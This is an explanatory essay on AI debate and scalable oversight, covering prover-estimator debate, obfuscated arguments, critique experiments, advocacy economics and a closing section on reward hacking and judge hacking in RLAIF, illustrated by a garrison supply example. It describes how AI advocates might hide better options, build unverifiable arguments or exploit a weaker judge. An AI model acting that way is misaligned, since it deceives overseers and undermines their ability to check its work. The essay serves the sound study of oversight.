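Sometimes the argument would be too long for any debater to write out. A trained system may recognise that a river is passable from patterns in a vast number of examples, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers the case where a version of the argument that people could follow would be about as long as all the training data. The advocate could instead make broad claims and expand only the one that the opponent disputes, but the opponent would still have to know which claim to dispute, which is the original problem.

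As a partial remedy, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes testing whether an advocate can answer the kind of question its argument depends on. In the factoring example, the opponent multiplies two primes it chose and asks a fresh copy of the advocate about the product. The opponent knows the answer, so it can expose a bluff. A headquarters could similarly ask the advocate's model about stretches of river that engineers have already surveyed. There is no general proof that this works, and for some kinds of problem nobody can efficiently construct test questions with known answers.

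### The prover and the estimator

In June 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, announced a procedure in which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. The current version of the theory is by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, who corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier draft. One AI system, the prover, makes a claim and defends it. The other, the estimator, only says how likely it thinks things are. A debate goes like this:

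1. The prover answers the question, for example by claiming that the barges cannot arrive in time, and the estimator gives a probability for that claim.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims. The referee draws a set of answers at random according to those probabilities and works out what they imply for the claim above.
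4. If the result differs from the estimator's earlier figure in the direction that the prover named, the prover gains in proportion to the gap. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses. The estimator's payoff is always the opposite.
5. The prover chooses one subclaim, ideally the one where the estimator is furthest from the truth, and the debate continues with that subclaim for higher stakes.
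6. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the small claim that remains, and the last and largest payment depends on how far the estimator's probability was from that judgment.

In earlier versions of debate, the opponent chose which subclaim to attack, so it needed to know where the mistake was. The estimator doesn't need to know, because it can spread its doubt across all the subclaims. Suppose neither side knows which of the 40 river claims is false. The estimator gives each a 2.5 per cent chance of being the false one, and the prover picks one and bets that the estimator was too doubtful about it. If the claim is true, as 39 of the 40 are, the prover gains 0.025 of the stake. If it is false, the prover loses 0.975. Across all 40 claims the gains and losses cancel, so the prover gains nothing on average from an argument whose flaw it can't locate itself.

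An honest prover can do better against a lying estimator by repeatedly choosing the subclaim where the estimator is most wrong. Eventually the estimator must either give a truthful figure, which contradicts its earlier one, or be checked by the human judge. The stakes rise each round so that the prover's gain at that point outweighs all its earlier losses.

The example of 40 claims is simplified. The estimator has to give a probability for every *combination* of answers, and 40 yes-or-no claims have more than a trillion combinations. The theorem therefore assumes only a few subclaims per round, and a real debate would have to group the river claims.

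The theorem also shows only that a good enough estimator exists that doesn't need too much more computation than the prover. The proof's construction needs the true answers at every step, so nobody could use it to build the estimator. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest training the estimator several times for each round of the prover's training, but the theorem doesn't settle whether that works in practice.

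### Arguments that survive a few errors

An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims cannot greatly change the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a chance ρε of being wrong, where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to such errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies support. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. For a chain of 40 river claims, ρ is 40, because a single error is enough to overturn the conclusion. One per cent doubt about each subclaim could then produce up to 40 per cent doubt about the conclusion, compared with 33 per cent if the errors are independent.

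Brown-Cohen and colleagues distinguish safety from usefulness. Safety means that a prover does not gain, on average, from making false claims, whether or not the argument is stable. Usefulness means that a true claim can win, which requires stability. The procedure rejects true unstable arguments along with false ones, so it guards against being fooled but doesn't solve the problem Barnes and Christiano posed, which was how to tell the two apart.

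A procedure that is "safe" in this sense can still leave a commander worse off. If the barges' advocate has to prove that they would work, and can offer only a long chain of reasoning, the procedure rejects the barges and the garrison's chance of supply stays at 60 per cent instead of 75. If the convoy's advocate has to prove that the barges would fail, the procedure rejects that argument instead, and the barges remain under consideration. The result could therefore depend on which side has to prove its case, and a commander worried about omitted options has good reason to put the burden on the system that wrote the list.

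Later work has simplified the procedure but kept the restriction. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) lets the opponent either dispute a subclaim or object that the whole argument is too sensitive. If an advocate says that 50 of 99 published papers support its view, one bad paper would reverse the majority, so the opponent can object and win. If the advocate says that two-thirds of the papers support its view when most don't, at least a quarter of the papers it relies on must be false support, and a random pick has at least a one-in-four chance of catching one. With the 40 river claims, each pick had a one-in-40 chance, so four picks gave only a 10 per cent chance.

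The difference becomes very large when arguments have several layers. Three layers of 99 subclaims contain 970,299 claims at the bottom, but if ρ is 4 in each layer, the opponent still catches a lie about once in 64 debates. Li and colleagues guarantee this for each question, not just on average, and honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. They also prove that no procedure can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box, meaning that it uses a person's answers but nothing about how the person reaches them. Better debate rules therefore will not solve the problem of long, fragile arguments unless theorists can assume something more about how people judge.

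Debate also relies on one of the two systems being truthful. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a single untrusted system. The verifier saves the system's state, asks about one step, restores the saved state and asks about another, so the system cannot use earlier questions to adjust its later answers. In a test based on the old experiment with handwritten digits, the verifier needed about 76 queries to the judge, compared with some 67 million for a direct check of the largest computation. But the guarantee fails if the system keeps notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't restore. It also covers only computations whose result holds despite a small share of wrong answers, so it too excludes a chain in which every step matters.

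### A test with small language models

Few researchers have tried to train models this way. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) set up prover-estimator debates about reading-comprehension questions, using Llama models with one to eight billion parameters and larger commercial models in place of the human judge. Training mostly failed. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent with no clear improvement, and the provers' rewards stayed near or below zero. In one debate printed in the paper, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly every claim a probability close to 50 per cent.

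The repair is supported by proofs but has not yet been demonstrated successfully. Guan and Hou do not think their failed experiment refutes the theory. It would be a poor refutation, because the debates were shallow and nobody measured obfuscation. They attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way language models learn, and argue that lack of scale does not fully explain it. However, they tried only small models, which could hardly break a claim into sensible parts, so the experiment can't show what larger ones would do.

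### When nobody can confirm the last claim

The repairs, like the original proposal, all depend on somebody judging the final small claim correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a dispute about software that narrows to which version of a library is installed, which a person can look up. A dispute about the barges might narrow to whether the enemy has guns in the eastern wood tonight. The answer may rest on one intercepted message from a source whose identity the commander isn't allowed to know, and no outside party can confirm it either.

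The theory offers little help here because it treats the judge's answer, or a sensor reading, as the truth by definition. If the sensor is wrong, or the commander has only a hunch, the payoffs reward the advocate that best predicts the sensor reading or the hunch. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues' *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) accordingly lists good human input as a separate requirement from a debate procedure that avoids obfuscated arguments.

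Suppose the staff can check 25 of the 40 river claims by measuring something or looking it up, but the other 15 rest on intelligence it can't confirm. Even an opponent with unlimited time could then expose the false claim only if it was among the 25. If each claim is equally likely to be the false one, the chance of that is 62.5 per cent.

Adding more reports may not help. Nine reports that the wood is empty look like a stable argument, because several would have to be wrong before the majority changed. But if all nine come from the same drone, one fault makes them all false. A commander who could walk into the wood would discover this by checking any one report, but one who can't will see only that the reports agree.

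A more promising approach is to ask how much the decision depends on the unconfirmed claim. Say the barges have an 85 per cent chance of success if the wood is empty and 45 per cent if it isn't, and the intelligence estimate is a 75 per cent chance that it is empty. The barges' overall chance is then 75 per cent, and they remain better than the convoy as long as the wood has more than a 37.5 per cent chance of being empty. The commander can therefore decide without knowing whether the guns are there, by judging whether the real chance that the wood is empty could be as low as half the estimate. The advocates can argue about that sensibly, using the source's record and the age of the message.

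Other cases have no such margin. If the convoy's chance were 74 per cent, the barges would be the better choice only if the chance that the wood was empty were above 72.5 per cent. No debate about one intercepted message could establish whether that chance was 72.5 or 75 per cent, and the commander would learn more by sending a scout.

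## A third view: independent options and critiques without a contest

On a third view, finding options is a separate job from arguing about them, and it matters more for preventing omissions, because nobody can debate the barges until somebody has thought of them. One person or system supplies options, another checks them, and neither has to win. Organisational theorists such as Herbert Simon and James March made a similar distinction, calling the work of finding and inventing options "search" and the work of weighing them "analysis". Debate is mainly a method of analysis, and it leads to search only when an advocate needs a new option to win.

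### Advocates for options that nobody is defending

In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), the political scientist Alexander George worked out an early version of this view for American presidents. He proposed that a president hear advisers argue for different policies while a neutral official, the custodian, manages the process. The custodian makes sure that each interesting option has an advocate, and can bring in someone from outside the government if nobody inside will speak for it. The custodian also makes up for differences in the resources that advocates need to argue well, and watches for malfunctions. George identified nine types of malfunction in past decisions about commitment, intervention and escalation.

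George gave this job to the president's national security assistant, who would have to stop advising on policy, defending it in public and carrying it out. He thought an official who favoured one policy would struggle to protect the other options. In his notes to *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, he cites a report that McGeorge Bundy, who held the post in 1965, favoured sending troops to the Dominican Republic. If the report was right, George thought, Bundy must have found it hard to keep the president's options open.

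Multiple advocacy includes a contest, but the custodian is responsible for filling gaps in the list. At the garrison, a custodian would see that the road and the air have advocates but the river has none, and would assign someone to argue for the river. The custodian doesn't need to know whether barges would work or are even available, but does need a way to sort options into kinds and notice when a kind is empty.

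Asking for every option may not be enough. George's notes cite a claim by James Thomson, a former official, that President Johnson's advisers settled on bombing North Vietnam even though he had asked for all the options. George adds that, according to other sources, Johnson had made it clear he did not intend to lose South Vietnam, so the advisers may have inferred which options to leave out. Under President Nixon, a system of formal studies ordered by the White House supplied an option that had no advocate. Neither the secretary of defense nor the secretary of state would take the political risk of recommending that the United States give up biological weapons, so the question had not reached the president. The studies brought it to him, and he renounced the weapons.

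In *Comment*, Destler (1972), whose account of the biological weapons decision George cited, doubts that a custodian could do the job. He objects that George defines the role carefully but says very little about how its holder would get the power to play it. George's example of a well-defined role was that of Robert Cutler, an assistant to President Eisenhower, but Cutler seems to have had far less influence than a custodian would need. Destler also quotes Theodore Sorensen, an aide to President Kennedy, who observed that a president choosing between conflicting advice is also choosing between advisers, and will be slow to overrule one whose prestige is at stake.

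Replacing the advisers with AI systems would ease Sorensen's problem, because a program loses no prestige when a commander rejects its plan. It would not solve Destler's problem, because a staff officer who notices that nobody has looked at the river would still need the authority to delay the briefing until somebody does.

The historical evidence is mixed and hard to interpret. George (1972), in *Rejoinder to "Comment" by I. M. Destler*, lists crises in which he thought multiple advocacy had helped, including the Formosa Strait in 1954–55 and Laos in 1961. But he credits it there with restraining questionable choices, not with finding better ones. Moens (1988), in *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, examined four issues from the first two years of the Carter administration, which came close to following George's model. He found that multiple advocacy did not produce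 multiple options when the advisers broadly agreed, and concluded that the custodian could then help by joining the debate, which George had ruled out. A later review, *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002), concluded that the practices had helped to uncover avoidable errors, but that governments had applied them so unevenly that they were hard to evaluate.

Moens's finding is also a warning about two copies of the same AI model, which may well miss the same options.

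### Red teams that write plans

Army red teams are already something like an outside source of options, though they often play the enemy in war games. Oren (2026) argues in *Maximize Your Returns*, an article published by the US Army War College, that red teams should generate courses of action as well as find faults in the staff's. He wants them to work throughout planning, in battalions and brigades as well as higher headquarters. He also wants their members to come from across the organisation and include reservists, whose civilian jobs give them experience that regular officers lack. For example, a reservist who runs a towing company might think of the barges before the planning staff did.

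In September 2024, Oren searched the Army's personnel structure, including the National Guard and the Army Reserve, and found only 235 red-team positions. The Army had stopped funding its red-team school at Fort Leavenworth three years earlier. Oren therefore proposes training people for existing posts, and concedes that planning with a red team may take longer.

His case rests on doctrine, interviews and historical examples, such as a retired general's account of how red-team analysis helped a division in Panama. He does not compare the options that staffs produced with and without a red team. The two jobs he gives the team also conflict somewhat. Officers who wrote the barge plan have a reason to be harder on the convoy than on their own work, which is why George kept his custodian out of the argument. A headquarters with enough people could have one part of the red team draft options and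 another criticise every plan, including the red team's.

### One critique instead of a debate

If criticism and option-writing are separate jobs, the criticism may not need to be a debate either. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this with AI systems in every role. A strong model proposed an answer to a problem, and the same model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with it. The proposer and critic then argued their positions over two rounds, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer argued for its own answer.

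The problems were 976 programming exercises and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver works out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Each had a known solution, so the researchers could check every verdict. They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 60 of 100 answers are right, a judge that approves everything is correct 60 per cent of the time but has a macro-F1 of 37.5 per cent, because it never catches a wrong answer.

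| Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems | Change from consultancy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0, or +7.3 with simpler instructions |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2, not significant |

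In the three pairings that improved, the rate at which judges approved wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected right answers about as often as before. A critic could give the judge something specific to check, such as an input that made a program fail.

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a gain. First, the critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when given the answer without any argument. In the two pairings that gained nothing, critic and judge were about equally good at this. Second, the judge must check the critic's claims. The judges that gained almost always worked through the problem themselves, with or without a critic. In the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge did so 67 to 82 per cent of the time when there was only a proposer, but 16 to 31 per cent of the time when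 there was also a critic, because it tended to summarise the disagreement instead of settling it.

The rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the pairings that gained from debate, a judge who saw only the answer and the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as after a full debate in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. The judge benefited from an independent check, and more advocacy did not replace it. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant did not close the gap with debate.

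This is good evidence that one critique can provide most of the benefit of a debate on problems like these. But five pairings is a small sample, and the three that gained were also the most capable, so the two conditions may partly be proxies for general ability. The researchers make no claim about what rebuttals contribute when developers use debate to train models.

A military plan is also harder to check than a program. A judge can check a critic's claim that a program fails on a certain input by working through that input, but a commander who is told that the river is too shallow may need the other side to produce the gauge reading. The judge in this experiment could see the whole problem from the start, and rebuttals could matter more when each party has only some of the facts.

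The critics also assessed only the answer they were given, without proposing alternatives. Nothing would prompt such a critic to mention the barges unless someone asked it whether the list was missing a better option.

### Showing people the paths not taken

People seldom ask that question themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Path Maps*, give the example of a teacher who asks an AI agent the price of aquarium tickets for a class. The agent assumes every child lives in the state and returns a price that is correct if they do. The teacher checks the price against the aquarium's website, finds no error, and then has to pay a surcharge at the door. The convoy plan could pass a staff's checks in the same way.

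Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 48 people with some statistical training to review analyses of two questions, one about whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs and the other about fights between capuchin monkeys. Each question had nine defensible analyses, with results ranging from negative to positive. Participants stated their beliefs before and after seeing the analyses. For one question they saw a single analysis, always one with the most extreme result. For the other they saw either three analyses or all nine, laid out so they could compare the choices behind each.

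The researchers measured how far people moved from their first belief towards an extreme result, on a scale from 0 (ignored it) to 1 (adopted it completely). People who saw several analyses moved 0.28 less, but they took more than two minutes longer and reported more mental effort. Nine analyses seemed to help little more than three, though that comparison was too small to be conclusive.

Afterwards, the researchers asked participants what they would try next. Only six named a specific alternative, and another ten said in general terms that they would change the model or the variables. One said a different approach might help but couldn't think what it would be. A commander who feels uneasy about the convoy may also be unable to think of an alternative.

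The design somewhat exaggerates the benefit, because a typical analysis would have misled people less than the most extreme one. The questions also had no single right answer, so the study measured how strongly people held to what they were shown, not whether they decided better. Finally, the researchers could show people the missing approaches only because human experts had already devised all nine.

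In a smaller study, *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) tested whether business users could spot what an AI system had left out. They showed ten marketing and sales professionals explanations of data analyses by a language model, warned them that the analyses often contained mistakes, and offered a bonus to those who did best. The participants noticed faulty logic more often than missing steps. Most did not notice that an explanation of sudden peaks in sales left out holidays, a familiar cause in their own trade.

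Virk and Liu then divided the explanations into clear steps for another 18 people and, for half the tasks, listed two alternatives to each step. The alternatives helped on some tasks and seemed to distract people on others. In one task, the system was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but had tested only $1,000. Eight of the nine people who saw only the steps noticed this, compared with four of the nine who also saw alternatives. Many of the alternatives were too technical for these readers to assess. The commander could likewise be unable to use an unfamiliar plan if it is listed without an explanation they can follow.

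### When more options confuse

A larger experiment with doctors found no clear benefit from showing several options. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 228 American critical-care physicians decided on fluids and blood-pressure-raising drugs for difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some saw one treatment recommended by an AI system, some saw two or three options to consider, and others saw options to avoid. Each physician also decided one case without help. A panel of five specialists had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

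Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose a top-rated treatment 56.3 per cent of the time, compared with 47.9 per cent for those who saw several options and 47.1 per cent for those who had no help. The difference between one recommendation and several options was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that several options made decisions worse, but it counts against the expectation that people reason better when a system offers them a choice instead of telling them what to do.

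The recommendations were often poor. Physicians who always followed the single recommendation would have chosen a top-rated treatment only 31.8 per cent of the time. The physicians who were shown one recommendation did better than that because many adjusted a bad recommendation to a similar but better treatment. Those who saw several options more often picked one from the list, whether or not the advice was good. In written comments, six participants, five of them from the group with several options, described confusion or discomfort when the system suggested different treatments. One found it frustrating to see opposing recommendations with similar confidence.

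Six people is a small number, but the complaint is common in studies of government. *The Polythink Syndrome*, a book about decisions on military intervention, argues that presidents' advisory groups are often fragmented and divided, so too much conformity can't explain all their poor decisions.

The sepsis study has two limits as evidence about omitted options. The same model produced all the options on a physician's list, so nobody tested an independent source. Every physician could also choose from the full set of 14 to 16 treatments, so the system could draw attention to a treatment but could not hide one. The study's clearest warning is about longer lists, since a commander who sees five plans instead of three may feel that the search is over and stop looking for ways to change them. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest showing the main recommendation first and letting users open the others.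 That would reduce confusion, but a busy commander might never open the option with the barges.

In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a different division of labour called "evaluative AI". The user puts forward hypotheses or options, and the system supplies evidence for and against each without recommending any. A commander considering the convoy would learn about the bridge within range of enemy guns as well as the good road surface, and could ask for the same kinds of evidence about the airdrop. This directly remedies uneven descriptions, because every option receives both kinds of evidence.

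Evaluative AI does less to correct omissions, because the commander must think of river transport before asking about it. Few participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues came up with specific alternatives. Evaluative AI would therefore need a separate source of options, such as a red team or a second planning system, whose suggestions the commander could examine.

### A second list can be one-sided too

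Suppose the garrison commander follows this advice and asks a second AI system for its own list. How much that helps depends on how often the two systems miss the same options. Say each system misses a better option in 40 cases out of 100. If their misses are independent, both lists will lack the option in only 16 cases. If both systems use the same transport database and the second misses nine in ten of the options that the first missed, both lists will lack the option in 36 cases.

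A defender of debate can reply that the second list may be as one-sided as the first. The second system might favour airdrops, describe the barges in two discouraging lines and add the unmanned rafts, which always run aground. The commander would then have two slanted lists and nobody whose job was to attack either. George had a similar worry about the Nixon White House. In his rejoinder to Destler, he complained of the limitations of its search for "pure" options without advocates, and his notes mention critics who had caught officials padding lists with "straw man" choices. Elasky and colleagues' second consultant also failed to match a critic, which suggests that a second opinion is of limited use if it doesn't check the first.

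Supporters of the third view can accept most of this and still do without a debate. Each system could write a list without seeing the other's and then criticise the other's list once, with no need to reward either system for beating the other. The barges would appear on only one list, so the commander would know to ask about them, and the system criticising the rafts would point out that they run aground.

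But a critic that isn't rewarded for winning may be too lenient. Elasky and colleagues did not train their critics to win, and the critics' mistakes were mostly approving bad answers rather than inventing faults in good ones. A defender of debate would expect a critic rewarded for winning to look harder for faults, though such a critic might also object to good plans.

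## Does rewarding advocates for winning make them disclose a better option?

An advocate rewarded for winning will look for the barges and mention them only if that helps it win. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, with lobbyists, lawyers and company managers as the advocates instead of AI systems. They have found fairly exact conditions under which competition between advocates brings out the truth. AI researchers have since trained models on such rewards and recorded what the models learned.

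### What silence tells a sceptical commander

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. The parties in its model supply verifiable information, so they can hide a fact but cannot invent one.

A decision-maker can sometimes get the whole truth from a single biased party of this kind. Suppose the road to the garrison has five bridges, and the convoy's advocate holds engineers' reports showing which are sound. If it shows reports for only three sound bridges, a sceptical commander assumes it would have shown a fourth if there were one, and treats the other two as unsound. An advocate with four sound bridges would therefore hurt its case by showing only three, so it shows all four. The same reasoning applies to any number of sound bridges, so the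 commander learns exactly which ones are sound.

This works only if the commander knows that there are five bridges and that the advocate favours the convoy. Milgrom and Roberts say that competition may be unnecessary when the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and the parties' preferences. A commander who has never considered the river isn't well informed in this sense, and won't notice that the advocate hasn't mentioned it.

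If the decision-maker is unsophisticated or ill informed, competition is not generally enough either. In the model, as Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) explain it in *Sequential Advocacy*, an unsophisticated decision-maker learns only what somebody reports. A second party therefore helps if it has a reason to report what the first one hid. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition can reduce or even remove the need for prior knowledge and scepticism if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if the decision-maker is trying to serve the parties' welfare.

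"Sufficiently opposed" is a demanding condition. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's (2011) restatement of the result in *Competition in Persuasion*, all the facts are revealed if, whatever they are, at least one party wants them known. The advocates for the convoy and the airdrop can disagree about every bridge and every aircraft and still not meet this condition, because if each is rewarded only when its own plan wins, neither wants the commander to know that barges would be better than both.

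### Two drug companies

Competition can even reduce what a decision-maker learns. Gentzkow and Kamenica give the example of two companies, each selling a drug that has a 20 per cent chance of working well for any given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy only if a drug's chance of working well is above 50 per cent. Each company can either release test results that show every patient whether its drug will work for them or release nothing.

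If neither company releases its results, each sells to 25 per cent of patients. If only one does, it sells to 20 per cent and its rival to 40, because patients who learn that the tested drug won't work for them may turn to the other. If both do, each sells to 34 per cent. So each company sells more by withholding its results, whatever its rival does, and patients learn nothing. Yet both companies would sell more if both released their results than if neither did.

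The outcome changes if each company can also publish results about its rival's drug. Each then wants to expose the other, and full disclosure becomes a stable outcome. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove more generally that competition is guaranteed not to leave the decision-maker less informed than collusion would, whatever the parties want, only if each party could reveal alone anything that all of them could reveal together. When this condition holds and all parties have access to the same information, adding parties or making their interests more opposed also does not reduce disclosure in the least informative outcomes that competition can produce.

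This is a reason for a headquarters to give every advocate the same databases and let each discuss any plan. Like a company that can test only its own drug, an airdrop advocate that can read only aircraft records can't investigate the alternatives.

However, the guarantee is only that competing advocates will reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded. If both would rather hide the barges, they would do so when colluding and might still do so when competing.

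Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that everyone reveals information at the same time and at no cost. AI advocates usually take turns, so one may withhold information that could prompt a damaging reply. The airdrop's advocate might not mention the guns near the bridge if it expects the convoy's advocate to respond by mentioning the guns near the drop zone. Another assumption is that nobody can drown out a rival with useless messages, but AI critics have learned to do something very similar.

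### Why two partisans search harder than one investigator

In these models the parties already have their information or can produce it without effort or expense. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked who would make the effort to find it. According to Beniers and colleagues, *Advocates* starts from the observation that an outsider can verify a decision more easily than the evidence behind it. A decision-maker therefore has to tie rewards to the decision, which discourages a single investigator from looking into both sides of a question.

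Suppose the commander plans to send six armoured cars with the convoy. Evidence of an ambush would justify ten, and evidence of an attack on the garrison's walls would justify two. If both turn up, six is still the right number. One officer investigates both questions and earns a bonus only if the plan changes, so finding both pieces of evidence is as bad for the officer as finding neither.

Suppose each search takes one unit of effort and succeeds 40 per cent of the time. One search gives the officer a 40 per cent chance of the bonus, and two give 48 per cent, the chance that exactly one succeeds. The second search adds only 8 points, so the bonus must be at least 12.5 units to make it worthwhile. At that minimum, the commander pays an average of 6 units for 2 units of effort. If each search succeeded half the time or more, no bonus of this kind would make the second search worthwhile.

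Now suppose two officers take one question each, and each earns a bonus only if the plan moves in their direction. Each has a 24 per cent chance of earning it, so a bonus of about 4.2 units is enough to make each officer search. The commander pays an average of 2 units for both searches, just enough to compensate the officers for their effort. *Partisan Advocates*, a later extension of this work, also finds that partisans are cheaper to hire than impartial agents when rewards can depend on the information supplied as well as on the decision.

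AI debate also ties the reward to a decision, the judge's verdict, so this argument is probably the best theoretical reason to expect advocates to search harder than a neutral adviser. But Beniers and colleagues point out that timing can weaken the incentive. If one partisan finds strong evidence early, the other can no longer win and may stop looking. The decision-maker then has to pay the second partisan for keeping the plan as it was, and sometimes pays someone who did nothing. They propose having the partisans search in turn, as when a spending ministry makes the case for its budget and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. The second searcher's reward can then depend on what the first one found. Proposer-critic debate follows the same order. However, searching in turn means either a slower decision or less searching.

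In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, each advocate starts with a known cause. The model explains why an officer assigned to look for ambushes would look hard for them, but not who would think of assigning somebody to the river, which was the job George gave his custodian.

### An option that nobody proposed

Nobody can count the plans missing from a list, because nobody knows how many the full list would contain. By contrast, a commander who sees reports on three of five bridges knows that two reports are missing.

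Armstrong and Vickers (2010), in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, analyse this situation. A principal lets an agent with different preferences choose a project, and can check the chosen project but does not know what else was available. Their original example, from an earlier version (Armstrong and Vickers, 2008), was merger control. The regulator sees only the merger that a company proposes, and a company that could merge with either of two others will propose the more profitable merger, even if the other merger would do more good once the company's customers are counted.

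*A Model of Probabilistic Rules for Project Acceptance*, inspired by their work, gives a numerical example. Project A is always available and is worth 9 to the agent and 10 to the principal. Project B is available 70 per cent of the time and is worth 7 to the agent and 100 to the principal. The agent can keep quiet about a project but can't lie about it. If the principal accepts anything worthwhile, the agent always proposes A and the principal gets 10. If the principal rules out A in advance, the agent proposes B whenever it can, and the principal gets 70 on average but nothing 30 per cent of the time.

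Armstrong and Vickers show that the principal's best rule is usually to set a minimum standard that rejects some good projects in the hope of drawing out better ones. If the agent has to work to find projects, the principal may also benefit from accepting some bad ones, since an agent that expects rejection won't search.

The garrison's commander could try the same thing by refusing in advance any plan with less than a 70 per cent chance of success. Suppose the first system favours the convoy but knows about the barges whenever they are available. If the commander refuses the convoy, the garrison has a 75 per cent chance of getting supplies when there are barges and no chance when there aren't. Accepting the convoy gives it a 60 per cent chance, so refusing is better only if barges are available more than 80 per cent of the time.

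The threat also has to be believable. Armstrong and Vickers assume that the principal can commit to a rule, but a commander with a hungry garrison who is offered only a convoy will send it. A system that can predict this has no reason to offer the barges. They also assume that the principal can check a project's value, but the commander doesn't know any plan's true chance of success. A second advocate could work better than the threat, because the commander would not have to reject a workable plan to find out whether a better one exists.

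### Scoring the garrison debate

Whether the second advocate discloses a better option depends on the scoring. Suppose both advocates know about the barges, and the commander correctly ranks every plan they are allowed to choose. The winner gets 1 point and the loser −1. Each pair in the table gives the convoy advocate's score first, then the airdrop advocate's.

| Scoring rule | Airdrop's advocate argues only for the airdrop | Airdrop's advocate names the barges |
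|---|---|---|
| Only listed options can win | Convoy adopted: 1, −1 | Convoy adopted: 1, −1 |
| Credit goes to whoever named the adopted option | Convoy adopted: 1, −1 | Barges adopted: −1, 1 |
| Credit as above, but adopting any river plan also costs each advocate 3 points | Convoy adopted: 1, −1 | Barges adopted: −4, −2 |

Under the first rule, the airdrop's advocate gains nothing by naming the barges. If the commander were less reliable, naming them would hurt the advocate's chances, because each sentence about barges leaves one fewer for the airdrop. The advocate also has no reason to look for barges.

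The second rule makes naming the barges worth 2 points. If the advocate doesn't yet know about them, a search with a one-in-ten chance of finding them is worth up to 0.2 points of effort. The convoy's advocate expects to lose to the barges, so it does better by proposing them itself. Irving and colleagues predicted this result for their holiday example, and it depends on letting advocates choose their answers and crediting them for the choice.

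The third rule covers advocates that both want the barges to stay unmentioned. Suppose an army office built the convoy's advocate and an air force office built the airdrop's, and each trained its system to protect its own budget. If the barges succeeded, both offices would lose money, so the airdrop's advocate would rather lose to the convoy than win with the barges. A debate that scores the winner exactly 1 and the loser −1 avoids this, because anything that hurts one advocate helps the other. The danger comes from preferences that the advocates bring from earlier training or from the people who run them.

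Crediting new options can encourage bad proposals, because an advocate that expects to lose can raise its average score by proposing a plan that will probably be rejected. If the airdrop's advocate proposes the unmanned rafts, and the commander wrongly accepts them one time in five, its average score rises from −1 to −0.6. If the organisers scored a rejected new plan at −3, the rafts would no longer be worth proposing, but neither would a sound barge plan that the advocate thinks has only a 40 per cent chance of persuading the commander. Stephenson's *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design* describes a similar trade-off in government, where the rules that make the best use of information are often not the ones that best encourage officials to gather it.

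### Training a critic against a proposer

The economists' models assume that advocates work out their best strategy. AI systems learn theirs through training, and the first large test of what they learn from debate came from Google DeepMind in August 2026. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve competition mathematics problems, with a weaker model as its judge. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, one model is trained using another's scores. Its main weakness is reward hacking, in which the model in training learns to exploit the scorer's mistakes instead of getting better at the task. This is called judge hacking when the scorer is a judge.

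A generator called Alice wrote a solution. A critic called Bob, the same model with different instructions, then argued against it. The judge read both and decided whether Alice's final answer was correct. The researchers collected eight separate verdicts and rewarded Alice with the share in her favor and Bob with the rest, so if six verdicts favored Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The judge did not change during training. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

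They compared this with two other ways of training Alice. In the baseline, the judge scored her solution without hearing a critic. In the other, a program checked her answer against the correct one, which gave a rough upper limit on what a judge could achieve.

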